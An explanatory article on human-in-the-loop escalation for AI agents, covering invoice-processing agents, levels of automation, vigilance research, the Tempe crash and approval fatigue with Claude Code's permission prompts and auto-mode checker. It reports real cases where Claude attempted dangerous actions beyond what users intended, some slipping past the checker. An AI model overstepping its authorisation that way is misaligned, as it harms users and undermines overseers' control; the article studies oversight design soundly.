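# Human-in-the-loop escalation: systems that handle routine cases alone and ask a person when a decision cannot be resolved

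## What an escalating system is

Human-in-the-loop escalation divides work between an automated system and a person. The system handles routine cases alone. When its instructions and evidence do not settle a decision, it passes only that decision to a person and keeps the rest of the task. The idea is older than computers, but it has a new use in AI agents, which are programs that run on language models and choose their own steps towards a goal.

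In an ordinary case, a company's accounts department uses an agent to prepare supplier invoices for payment. Most invoices match one supplier in the company's records, and the agent enters them without asking anyone. Then an invoice arrives from Hansen Transport, and the records list two firms with that name, one in Aarhus and one in Odense. Nothing on the invoice shows which one sent it, so the agent sets it aside, asks someone in the department, and moves on to the next invoice. An hour later, the person replies that it came from the Odense firm, and the agent finishes preparing it for payment.

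Some commercial software already works roughly like this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for invoices, drafts the accounting entries and stops when it cannot confidently identify the vendor. The agent follows the five steps of the loop: run, detect, ask, wait and resume.

The agent imports each PDF, extracts the text and searches for the sender among the company's vendors. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it looks for exact matches on government registration numbers and for similar names and addresses. If exact matching fails, it uses an AI search of past transactions. Detection occurs when none of these searches identifies a vendor with enough confidence. The trigger is whatever determines this, such as a rule, a score or a separate program.

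To ask, the agent shows a badge on its icon and a message that explains the problem, as Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* sets out. The supervisor can correct the record by hand or type an instruction in everyday language. Meanwhile the invoice sits in a safe waiting state, a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm until an answer comes. An unfinished draft is close to ideal for this, since nothing gets worse for some hours except perhaps a payment deadline. Each PDF also has its own agent task, so a question about one invoice need not hold up the others. (A robotaxi that asks remote staff for help has a harder time of it, because it waits in traffic.)

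Once the supervisor presses Confirm, the agent resumes the same task. The instruction applies only to the current step, so the agent would ask about the two Hansens again next month unless someone cleaned up the records. When an agent keeps stopping on one problem, Microsoft suggests fixing the records by adding the vendors, customers and items it frequently needs.

### Coherence breaks

The Hansen invoice is an example of a coherence break, a point where the system's instructions, evidence or plans conflict or are incomplete, so they no longer determine a single action. Such breaks commonly take three forms, and each needs a different kind of answer.

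The simplest reason to escalate is missing information. The agent needs one more fact to settle the Hansen case, and the same is true when an order comes from a customer who is not in the records. In both cases, the person supplies the missing fact.

Contradictory information is a different problem from too little information. An invoice might carry the registration number of one vendor and the name and address of another. Or the agent might have instructions to pay early whenever the supplier offers a discount, and also to hold all large invoices until the end of the month. More searching may not resolve the conflict, and somebody has to decide which source or instruction to follow.

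In the third form, the agent knows what to do and is technically able to do it, but no one has given it the authority, so it needs a person's permission. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates capability from authority: an agent that can spend money or delete a database does not thereby have permission to do so for every goal. The Payables Agent can create a record for a new vendor, but the record starts out blocked, and no invoice from that vendor goes through until a person unblocks it. Companies usually confirm a new vendor and its bank account by phoning the vendor's finance department, and in many places they must do this to pass an audit. The stop is therefore right even if the invoice is perfectly clear.

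Such situations arose in older software too, but its designers could list most of them beforehand. Foster argues that a conventional program carries out a policy that exists before any case arrives, so people can inspect and test that policy, whereas an agent works out its course of action as it goes, often from vague or conflicting goals. If he is right, nobody can list every coherence break in advance. Designers can instead write what Foster calls an escalation policy, a set of criteria for when the agent should proceed and when it should pause for human input. Such a policy weighs the delay and the demand on human attention against the risk of a bad or irreversible action. His paper is a research agenda and does not test any particular policy.

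An agent can also make a mistake without a coherence break. If the records had held only the Aarhus firm, the agent might have matched the Odense invoice to it with full confidence. It would have found no conflict or gap, so it would not have asked anyone. A wrong action that no trigger flags is a silent error, and escalation alone does not protect against it.

### Three arrangements of oversight

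There are two other ways to keep a person involved besides escalation. With action-by-action approval, the system asks permission before each action, or each action of a given kind, even when there is no doubt about it. Permission prompts in coding agents are a familiar example. With continuous monitoring, a person watches the system while it runs and is responsible for noticing when something looks wrong and stepping in.

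In escalation, a person makes one decision and the system then continues the task. This differs from handing over the whole task, as happens with the stop button in Microsoft's software. A stopped task cannot restart, and a person may have to finish the document by hand.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Who watches for trouble | What starts the person's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The system, apart from the one decision it passes on | The trigger | A coherence break that the trigger detects |
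| Action-by-action approval | The system, after permission | The person, at each request | Every action, or every action of a listed kind |
| Continuous monitoring | The system | The person, all the time | Something that looks wrong to the person |
| Handing over the whole task | The person, from then on | The person | A failure or limit that ends the system's part |

Real products combine escalation with mandatory approval. The Payables Agent escalates when it is uncertain, but Microsoft classes creating a vendor and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk and always requires human approval for them. Some steps that are compulsory in the preview version are due to become optional, so the product may move from approval towards escalation. The distinction is blurry anyway, since if a company grants its agent very little authority, nearly every action falls outside it and the escalating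 system behaves like one that asks permission for everything.

People use the term "in the loop" differently, so two people can agree that a system needs a human in the loop and have quite different jobs in mind for that human. The marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec uses "in the loop" for an agent that pauses for a human decision, "on the loop" for one that keeps running while a person monitors it, and "at the edge" for one that handles routine cases and escalates exceptions. Barshi, who writes about automation in aviation, uses "in the loop" to mean that a person controls the machine directly.

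### Management by exception and the levels of automation

The idea of calling on a supervisor only for exceptions comes from the management of people. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to Towne in 1886 and to Taylor, who in 1911 advised that managers receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and bad results. In the mid-1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. They called the wider field supervisory control, in which a machine decides for itself over short periods and within limits, while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes.

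Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. They proposed a scale of levels of automation, and the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives their motive: they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In the version that appears in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the ten levels come to this:

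1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to report.
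10. It acts alone and takes no account of the person.

A system that needs a person to approve each action is at level 5. An escalating system's level on the scale changes from case to case. It might work at level 7 or 8 on ordinary invoices and drop to level 3 for the Hansen invoice, where it offers two candidates and the person picks one.

The scale contains no rule for when to make that drop. Dekker and Woods complain that neither the scale nor much of the literature around it explains how a supervisor should decide when to step in or back off. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers a similar criticism by noting that the 1978 report was never meant to guide system design. That seems a fair defense of Sheridan and Verplank, but the designer of an escalating system still has to look elsewhere for a rule on when to escalate.

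The National Research Council advised keeping tasks with more uncertainty and risk at lower levels of automation. Passing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer may decide it. An instruction to a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. This approach assigns a level to each kind of task beforehand, as Microsoft does with vendor creation, whereas escalation also has to sort cases within one kind of task. Annett and Giordano (2026) combine preset levels with escalation in *Losing the Loop*, a recent essay that adapts the levels for military use. They call passive monitoring insufficient and propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, but they don't test whether these checkpoints work.

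People who work with automation sometimes want to be involved before something goes wrong. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, compared management by consent, in which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, with management by exception, in which it can start actions on its own. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was heavy or tasks were less critical. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point, which may partly explain their caution. Preferences are weak evidence about safety, but the shift suggests that the pilots did not always consider consent practical.

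Deciding what counts as an exception is also difficult. Dekker and Woods distinguish an exception from an anomaly, which is a departure from what the process should look like. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly. An exception arises only if the crews are not handling the convergence well, or soon will not be. A computer can measure distances and traffic density fairly easily, but judging how well others will cope is much harder. Similarly, an unusually large invoice is an anomaly, but it needs a person only if the agent cannot deal with it properly.

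In one study of the exception manager's job, working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers went through simulated incidents in a future airspace where aircraft choose their own routes. Controllers who stepped in early found it hard to justify taking back authority and struggled with the workload. Those who waited had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be deteriorating. Having a computer flag the exceptions did not remove the dilemma, because its threshold typically came too early or too late. An agent that handles invoices has more time to gather evidence than a controller with aircraft in motion, but it also needs a threshold, which can still be too early or too late.

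### False alarms and missed escalations

A false alarm is a case that the system sends to a person but would have handled correctly alone. A missed escalation is a case that the system settles alone but should have sent to a person. Suppose the accounts agent processes 1,000 invoices in a month, and 50 of them need a human decision.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 40 | 20 |
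| Agent did not ask | 10 | 930 |

The agent asked 60 questions, of which 40 were necessary and 20 were false alarms. It missed another 10 necessary escalations, so it should have asked 50 questions in total. Its precision, the share of its questions that were necessary, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of necessary questions that it asked, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Now suppose the company makes the trigger more sensitive, and the agent asks 150 questions, 48 of them necessary. Recall rises to 96% and precision falls to 32%. The company catches eight more cases but gets 82 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong payment is compared with an interruption, which recall and precision don't measure.

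An agent that never asks makes the right choice about asking in 95% of cases, because 950 of the 1,000 invoices didn't need a person. Judged by accuracy alone, it would look excellent, even though its recall is zero. An agent that asks permission for every invoice has perfect recall in theory, but its precision is only 5%. Microsoft reports that it tested the Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios. The tests measured how accurately the agent extracted data, matched vendors and suggested accounts. An agent could do well on all of these measures and still ask at the wrong times.

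False alarms are also easier for a company to see than missed escalations. A person sees every false alarm, although confirming that it was one requires a record of what the agent would have done unaided. The 10 missed escalations are among the 940 invoices that nobody was asked about. Some will have been handled correctly by luck, since a guess between two Hansens is right about half the time, and the rest are silent errors. If an auditor drew 94 of these invoices at random, the sample would contain, on average, one of the ten.

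## What constant human supervision costs and what it catches

Continuous monitoring and action-by-action approval both depend on a person noticing mistakes. This works tolerably well for a system that often goes wrong, because the supervisor gets plenty of practice and has good reason to stay alert. A reliable system is harder to supervise because its mistakes are rare, and people get worse at spotting a mistake after reviewing many correct actions in a row.

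### Looking for rare mistakes

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before starting to miss signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for this and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than during it, although the jumps were no harder to see. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

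Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse was enough to miss one. In screening work, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays up until the expert chooses to move on. A permission request also waits on the screen. People still miss things that rarely appear, even though the extra time should make the job easier.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find tools in jumbled, semi-transparent pictures that roughly imitated baggage X-rays. They found that rarity made people "disturbingly" inaccurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold in an artificial screening task. Accuracy can fall further when targets are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which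 players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People seem to miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one, not because they are worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory calls the amount of evidence they want the criterion, and their ability to tell a target from clutter sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found no reliable change in sensitivity when targets became rare, but the criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". In the studies they cite, rarity alone raised miss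 rates from 10% to 30 or 40%.

The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem for workplaces without such feedback. A person who approves an agent's actions usually works without it, since they hear nothing after a good approval and may hear nothing for weeks after a bad one.

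Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and, as their title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The cause matters in practice because rest breaks might restore attention, but they wouldn't obviously change the expectations of someone who has learned that targets are nearly always absent.

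Experience does little to stop people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers among the people who miss them. One series of experiments tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher on the same task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

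In the example of the 1,000 invoices, someone who approves every one is looking for the 5% that need a human decision. If the agent escalates instead, two-thirds of the invoices that reach the person deserve attention, so rarity is no longer much of a problem. But looking for missed escalations among the remaining invoices would be harder than checking all 1,000, because only about 1% of those remaining need a human decision.

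### Complacency and the Tempe crash

People who watch a machine also come to trust it. Automation complacency is the poor monitoring that results when an automated system has rarely caused problems for its operator. Making a system more reliable can therefore make human supervision of it less effective.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed the research on complacency as part of a crash investigation. Researchers had found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. They had also found that operators detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for its failures. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at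 Volvo in which almost 30% of the participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

The crash that prompted the NTSB's review happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along a route it had been round once already that evening. An operator sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. A woman began to walk across the road with a bicycle at her side, away from any crosswalk, and the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

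| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its response for one second |
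| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software reclassified the woman several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators said they occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

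Uber built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to handle any real emergency. Nor would the software brake hard merely to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. It gave the operator no alert when the pause began, so she could intervene in time only if she was already paying attention.

She was watching a television show. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

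The NTSB's findings suggest that the crash reflects a problem with monitoring, not just one careless employee. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and also held Uber responsible for doing too little about a foreseeable risk. She had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and Uber had never reprimanded her. In late 2017 she received an award for her performance. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

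Continuous monitoring can therefore stop without anyone noticing. The car drove the same way whether the operator looked at the road or at her phone, so nobody learned that she had stopped watching until the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. They also required more staff, since each car needed two operators and someone else had to read the camera system's reports.

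Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on anyone's attention, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the braking's performance, but other tests of the same kind of braking also suggested that it is effective.

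### Approval fatigue

Action-by-action approval is not necessarily safer than monitoring. The system has to wait for a response, whereas a car carries on if its driver looks away from the road, but a developer can click to approve an action without paying attention to it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention people give to permission requests as the requests pile up.

The best evidence on constant human supervision comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command or editing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most individual and small-team accounts would instead start in "auto mode", where a separate checker reviews proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the checker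 with people.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and worked in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The checker, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%).

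Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed permission from both the checker and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the checker alone. Testers caught 6 of the 116 that the checker missed, about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate.

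Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points and don't track anyone's attention as it declines. The drop still seems consistent with Mackworth's clock test and the research on rare targets. The early figure is in some ways more worrying, because it means that most people approved the dangerous command before they had much time to get tired.

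These numbers may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped out the test environment. The vendor recorded only their decisions, so some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway. People paid to get through a session may also click faster than people who have to live with the result. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

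Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made that product the default. The company also benefits when people let its agents run for longer. The checker's job is to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a set of clearly dangerous commands may suit it unusually well. The published results don't include how often the checker blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

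I would be surprised if careful independent researchers found the same 13.6% among developers working on their own code. But the human figure would have to rise more than sixfold to close the gap.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their mode and the company's systems selected which sessions to flag, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to who approved the actions.

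Anthropic reports that users outside the experiment approve 97% of permission prompts; the earlier article put it at 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and someone who approved everything unread would approve 100%. Their rates are almost identical, even though the second person catches no dangerous commands. Telling them apart requires cases where the right answer is known to be no, which the tester experiment supplied.

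With a 97% approval rate, the prompts seldom changed what the agent did. In 97 cases out of 100, they interrupted both the agent and the user, and the agent then went ahead as planned. Some of those interruptions may have been worthwhile as a precaution, but a user who gets dozens a day has an obvious reason to look for a way to avoid them.

A strict approval policy can result in less oversight than a looser one that people are willing to leave on, because people tire of the prompts and bypass them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The payroll company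 Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for commands. This doesn't show that they read plans thirteen times as carefully, because they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring that the software be built another way. But they must be reading the plans to reject so many. It probably helps that a plan arrives before the work starts and concerns something the user has to decide.

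### What the supervision costs

The most visible cost is staff. According to the NTSB, Uber's center in Tempe had 40 test cars, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors at the time of the crash. That is more than six operators per car, even after the company had cut the crew to one. Test driving is an extreme case, but any post staffed around the clock needs at least four people working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays and illness. The cost stays the same whether or not anything goes wrong, and it grows with each additional system unless one person watches several.

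When a person must approve every action, the time required depends on the number of actions. As an invented example, suppose a person takes 30 seconds to review and approve an invoice. A thousand invoices a month then take a little over eight hours. If the agent escalates only 60 of them, and each question takes three minutes because the person has to work out what is going on, the total is three hours. A more sensitive trigger that asks 150 questions raises the total to seven and a half hours, so an escalating system that asks too often can take nearly as much time as full approval.

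An interruption takes up more time than the answer itself. The person has to stop other work and then get back into it, and the agent has to wait for the answer. An agent that needs approval every few minutes can't do much overnight. Anthropic says that auto-mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. This is weak evidence of how much interruptions slow work down, because the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Somebody also has to review the pull requests, so part of the supervision has moved from individual commands to the finished work.

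People may already be the largest expense in running some agents. In *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers from the summer of 2026, McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of variable run costs for a banking customer-service agent. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites the figure in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. He reports it accurately, including its restriction to one kind of agent, and adds that it will differ elsewhere.

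McKinsey offers less evidence than "found" suggests, however. It says that running the model "frequently" accounts for 20 to 25% of such an agent's variable costs, with oversight at 70 to 75%, but gives no sample or method. The percentages also exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost must be lower. That share can also mislead because it rises when models become cheaper to run, even if the amount of oversight stays the same.

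For banking customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. Reviewing every run at the same depth would cost five to ten times as much. Companies that tried to do so would probably review each run less thoroughly, which is the same problem that approval fatigue causes. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions arise and each takes less time to review.

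Agents can still save money when people oversee them. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four human teams provide oversight, and the total cost still falls from about $50–150 per customer to about $10–30. These are a consultancy's estimates based on "standard benchmarks", so they are rough at best. Going by them, a company can probably afford a good deal of human oversight, provided that it uses people where their attention changes the outcome.

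### What a watcher can catch

The main argument for constant supervision is that a person can catch errors the agent doesn't notice. If the agent confidently matches the Odense invoice to the Aarhus firm, a clerk who happens to know that the Aarhus firm closed last year will immediately see that something is wrong. The clerk can catch this however confident the agent is, because the clerk knows something that isn't in the records.

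The Tempe crash is also evidence for this. The software detected the woman but for more than four seconds did not treat her as on course for a collision. A person looking at the road would have seen somebody walking across it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity, and that Uber should have done more to keep the operator attentive.

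Coding agents provide similar evidence. To test its checker, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. It found some of them because an employee was paying attention and denied the action. The checker let through about nine of the cases (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request may not mean that it can overwrite the code's history. The person who gave the instruction is well placed to know what it was meant to cover.

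Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and we can't tell from it how many dangerous actions the employees themselves approved. Anthropic says in the earlier article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. In the August announcement, it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on.

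This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure. The testers' results show how people perform when one dangerous request appears in a stream of ordinary ones. Someone who reviews a single database change before it goes live has fewer things to look at and a good reason to expect that one of them might be wrong. No experiment here measures how well people do at that, so the case for it rests partly on judgment, but people seem better able to give the kind of attention it requires.

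Some checkpoints may also be worth keeping even if they rarely catch anything. The Business Times piece argues that a bank may need one for audit or accountability, as long as the bank can explain what risk it controls. This condition matters because a person can be accountable on paper without a realistic chance of preventing the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic quoted in The Straits Times column, calls this position the "moral crumple zone", because the human in an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

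## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

If human attention is worth using only where it changes the outcome, an escalating system needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. The usual method compares the expected loss from acting alone with the expected loss from asking. Suppose the system would get a decision wrong with probability p if it acted alone, and a wrong decision causes a loss L. The expected loss from acting alone is then pL. Asking a person causes a loss c, which covers their time and any delay, and the person may also get the decision wrong. If they do so with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + hL.

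Asking is the cheaper choice when c + hL is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > h + c/L

A question is worth asking when the system's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of a mistake. If a question costs $5, a mistake costs $500 and the person is wrong 2% of the time, the system should ask when its own chance of error is above 0.02 + 5/500, or 3%.

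### A thousand decisions a day

Suppose the prices are the same and an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. It has a 0.2% chance of error on each of 950 decisions and a 30% chance on each of the other 50.

| Policy | Questions | Expected wrong decisions | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 16.9 | $8,450 |
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 20 | $15,000 |
| Ask about the 50 doubtful decisions | 50 | 2.9 | $1,700 |
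| Ask about 30 of the 50, plus 20 false alarms | 50 | 8.9 | $4,680 |

Asking about everything costs the most and produces more wrong decisions than never asking, because the person errs on 2% of the routine cases and the agent alone would err on only 0.2%. This assumes that the person's answer replaces the agent's. Someone who sees a correct draft might err less often, though people pay little attention to a long run of drafts that are nearly all correct.

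The trigger in the last row is closer to what a real one achieves. The agent asks as many questions as it would with the perfect trigger, but the total cost is almost three times as high, mostly because the trigger misses 20 doubtful decisions. A missed decision costs $150 on average when the agent acts alone and would cost $15 if it asked, so each miss wastes $135. A false alarm wastes $14. Catching one more doubtful decision is therefore worth up to nine extra false alarms.

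The same prices can be used to compare the accounts agent's two triggers on its 1,000 monthly invoices. The more sensitive trigger caught eight more cases than the old one and raised 82 more false alarms. If the invoices carried the risks in this example, the extra catches would save $1,080 and the extra false alarms would waste $1,148, so the old trigger would be slightly better. The sensitive trigger would be better if a wrong payment cost more than about $590.

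### How the threshold moves

With c at $5 and h at 2%, the threshold depends on the size of the possible loss:

| Loss from a mistake | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $5 | 102%, so never |
| $10 | 52% |
| $50 | 12% |
| $500 | 3% |
| $5,000 | 2.1% |
| $50,000 | 2.01% |

When the possible loss is small, the cost of asking matters most. Spending $5 to prevent a $5 mistake isn't worthwhile, however unsure the system is. As the loss grows, c/L, the cost of asking divided by the loss, shrinks towards zero, and the threshold for asking falls to just above h, the probability that the person is wrong. The threshold can't fall below h, because below that point the person is more likely to be wrong than the system, and asking makes the outcome worse even if it is free.

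High stakes justify asking a person to check a decision only if the person is better at it than the system. They also make it worthwhile to improve the person's accuracy. Suppose a second reviewer adds $20 to each question and cuts the human error rate from 2% to 0.5%. For a $5,000 decision, the expected cost of asking falls from $105 to $50. For a $500 decision, it rises from $15 to $27.50, so one reviewer is enough.

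### The reject option and the cost of interrupting people

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer, which engineers call the reject option. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects a case when its chance of error exceeds the cost of rejection divided by the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers only if it is more than 80% sure of one category, so it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. A trigger therefore only has to put each case on the right side of the threshold, which is easier than estimating p exactly.

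Chow's rule has a more general form that allows for the person's mistakes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the costs of rejecting a case, getting it wrong and getting it right. If a right answer costs nothing, an error costs L and a rejection costs c + hL (the cost of asking plus the expected cost of the person's mistakes), the threshold is h + c/L. The rule also works when a decision can go wrong in several ways. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) formally states that the classifier should reject once its expected loss reaches the cost of rejection. An invoice with a 10% chance of a $500 mistake and a 30% chance of a $20 one has an expected loss of $56, well above the $15 that a question costs in the example.

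A classifier with a reject option either answers or passes the case on. Software that assists people can often do nothing instead. In 1999 Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could create the appointment, ask first or stay out of the way. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. With some invented values, the calculation looks like this:

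| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8q, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2q and acting is worth q. The program should do nothing when q is below 30%, ask when it is between 30% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher. These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold for acting drops.

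The cost of a question also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, compared the cost of interrupting a person now with the cost of waiting until they would have looked anyway. Suppose a clerk checks the agent's questions every hour, so a new question waits half an hour on average. If the delay costs $2 an hour, waiting costs $1 and a $5 interruption isn't worthwhile. If a loaded truck is standing idle at $60 an hour, waiting costs $30 and the agent should interrupt. Ten of the $2-an-hour questions together might justify one interruption, since reading ten in a row disrupts the clerk less than ten separate messages would. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the messages' individual values can overstate a bundle's value, because messages that arrive together often concern the same thing.

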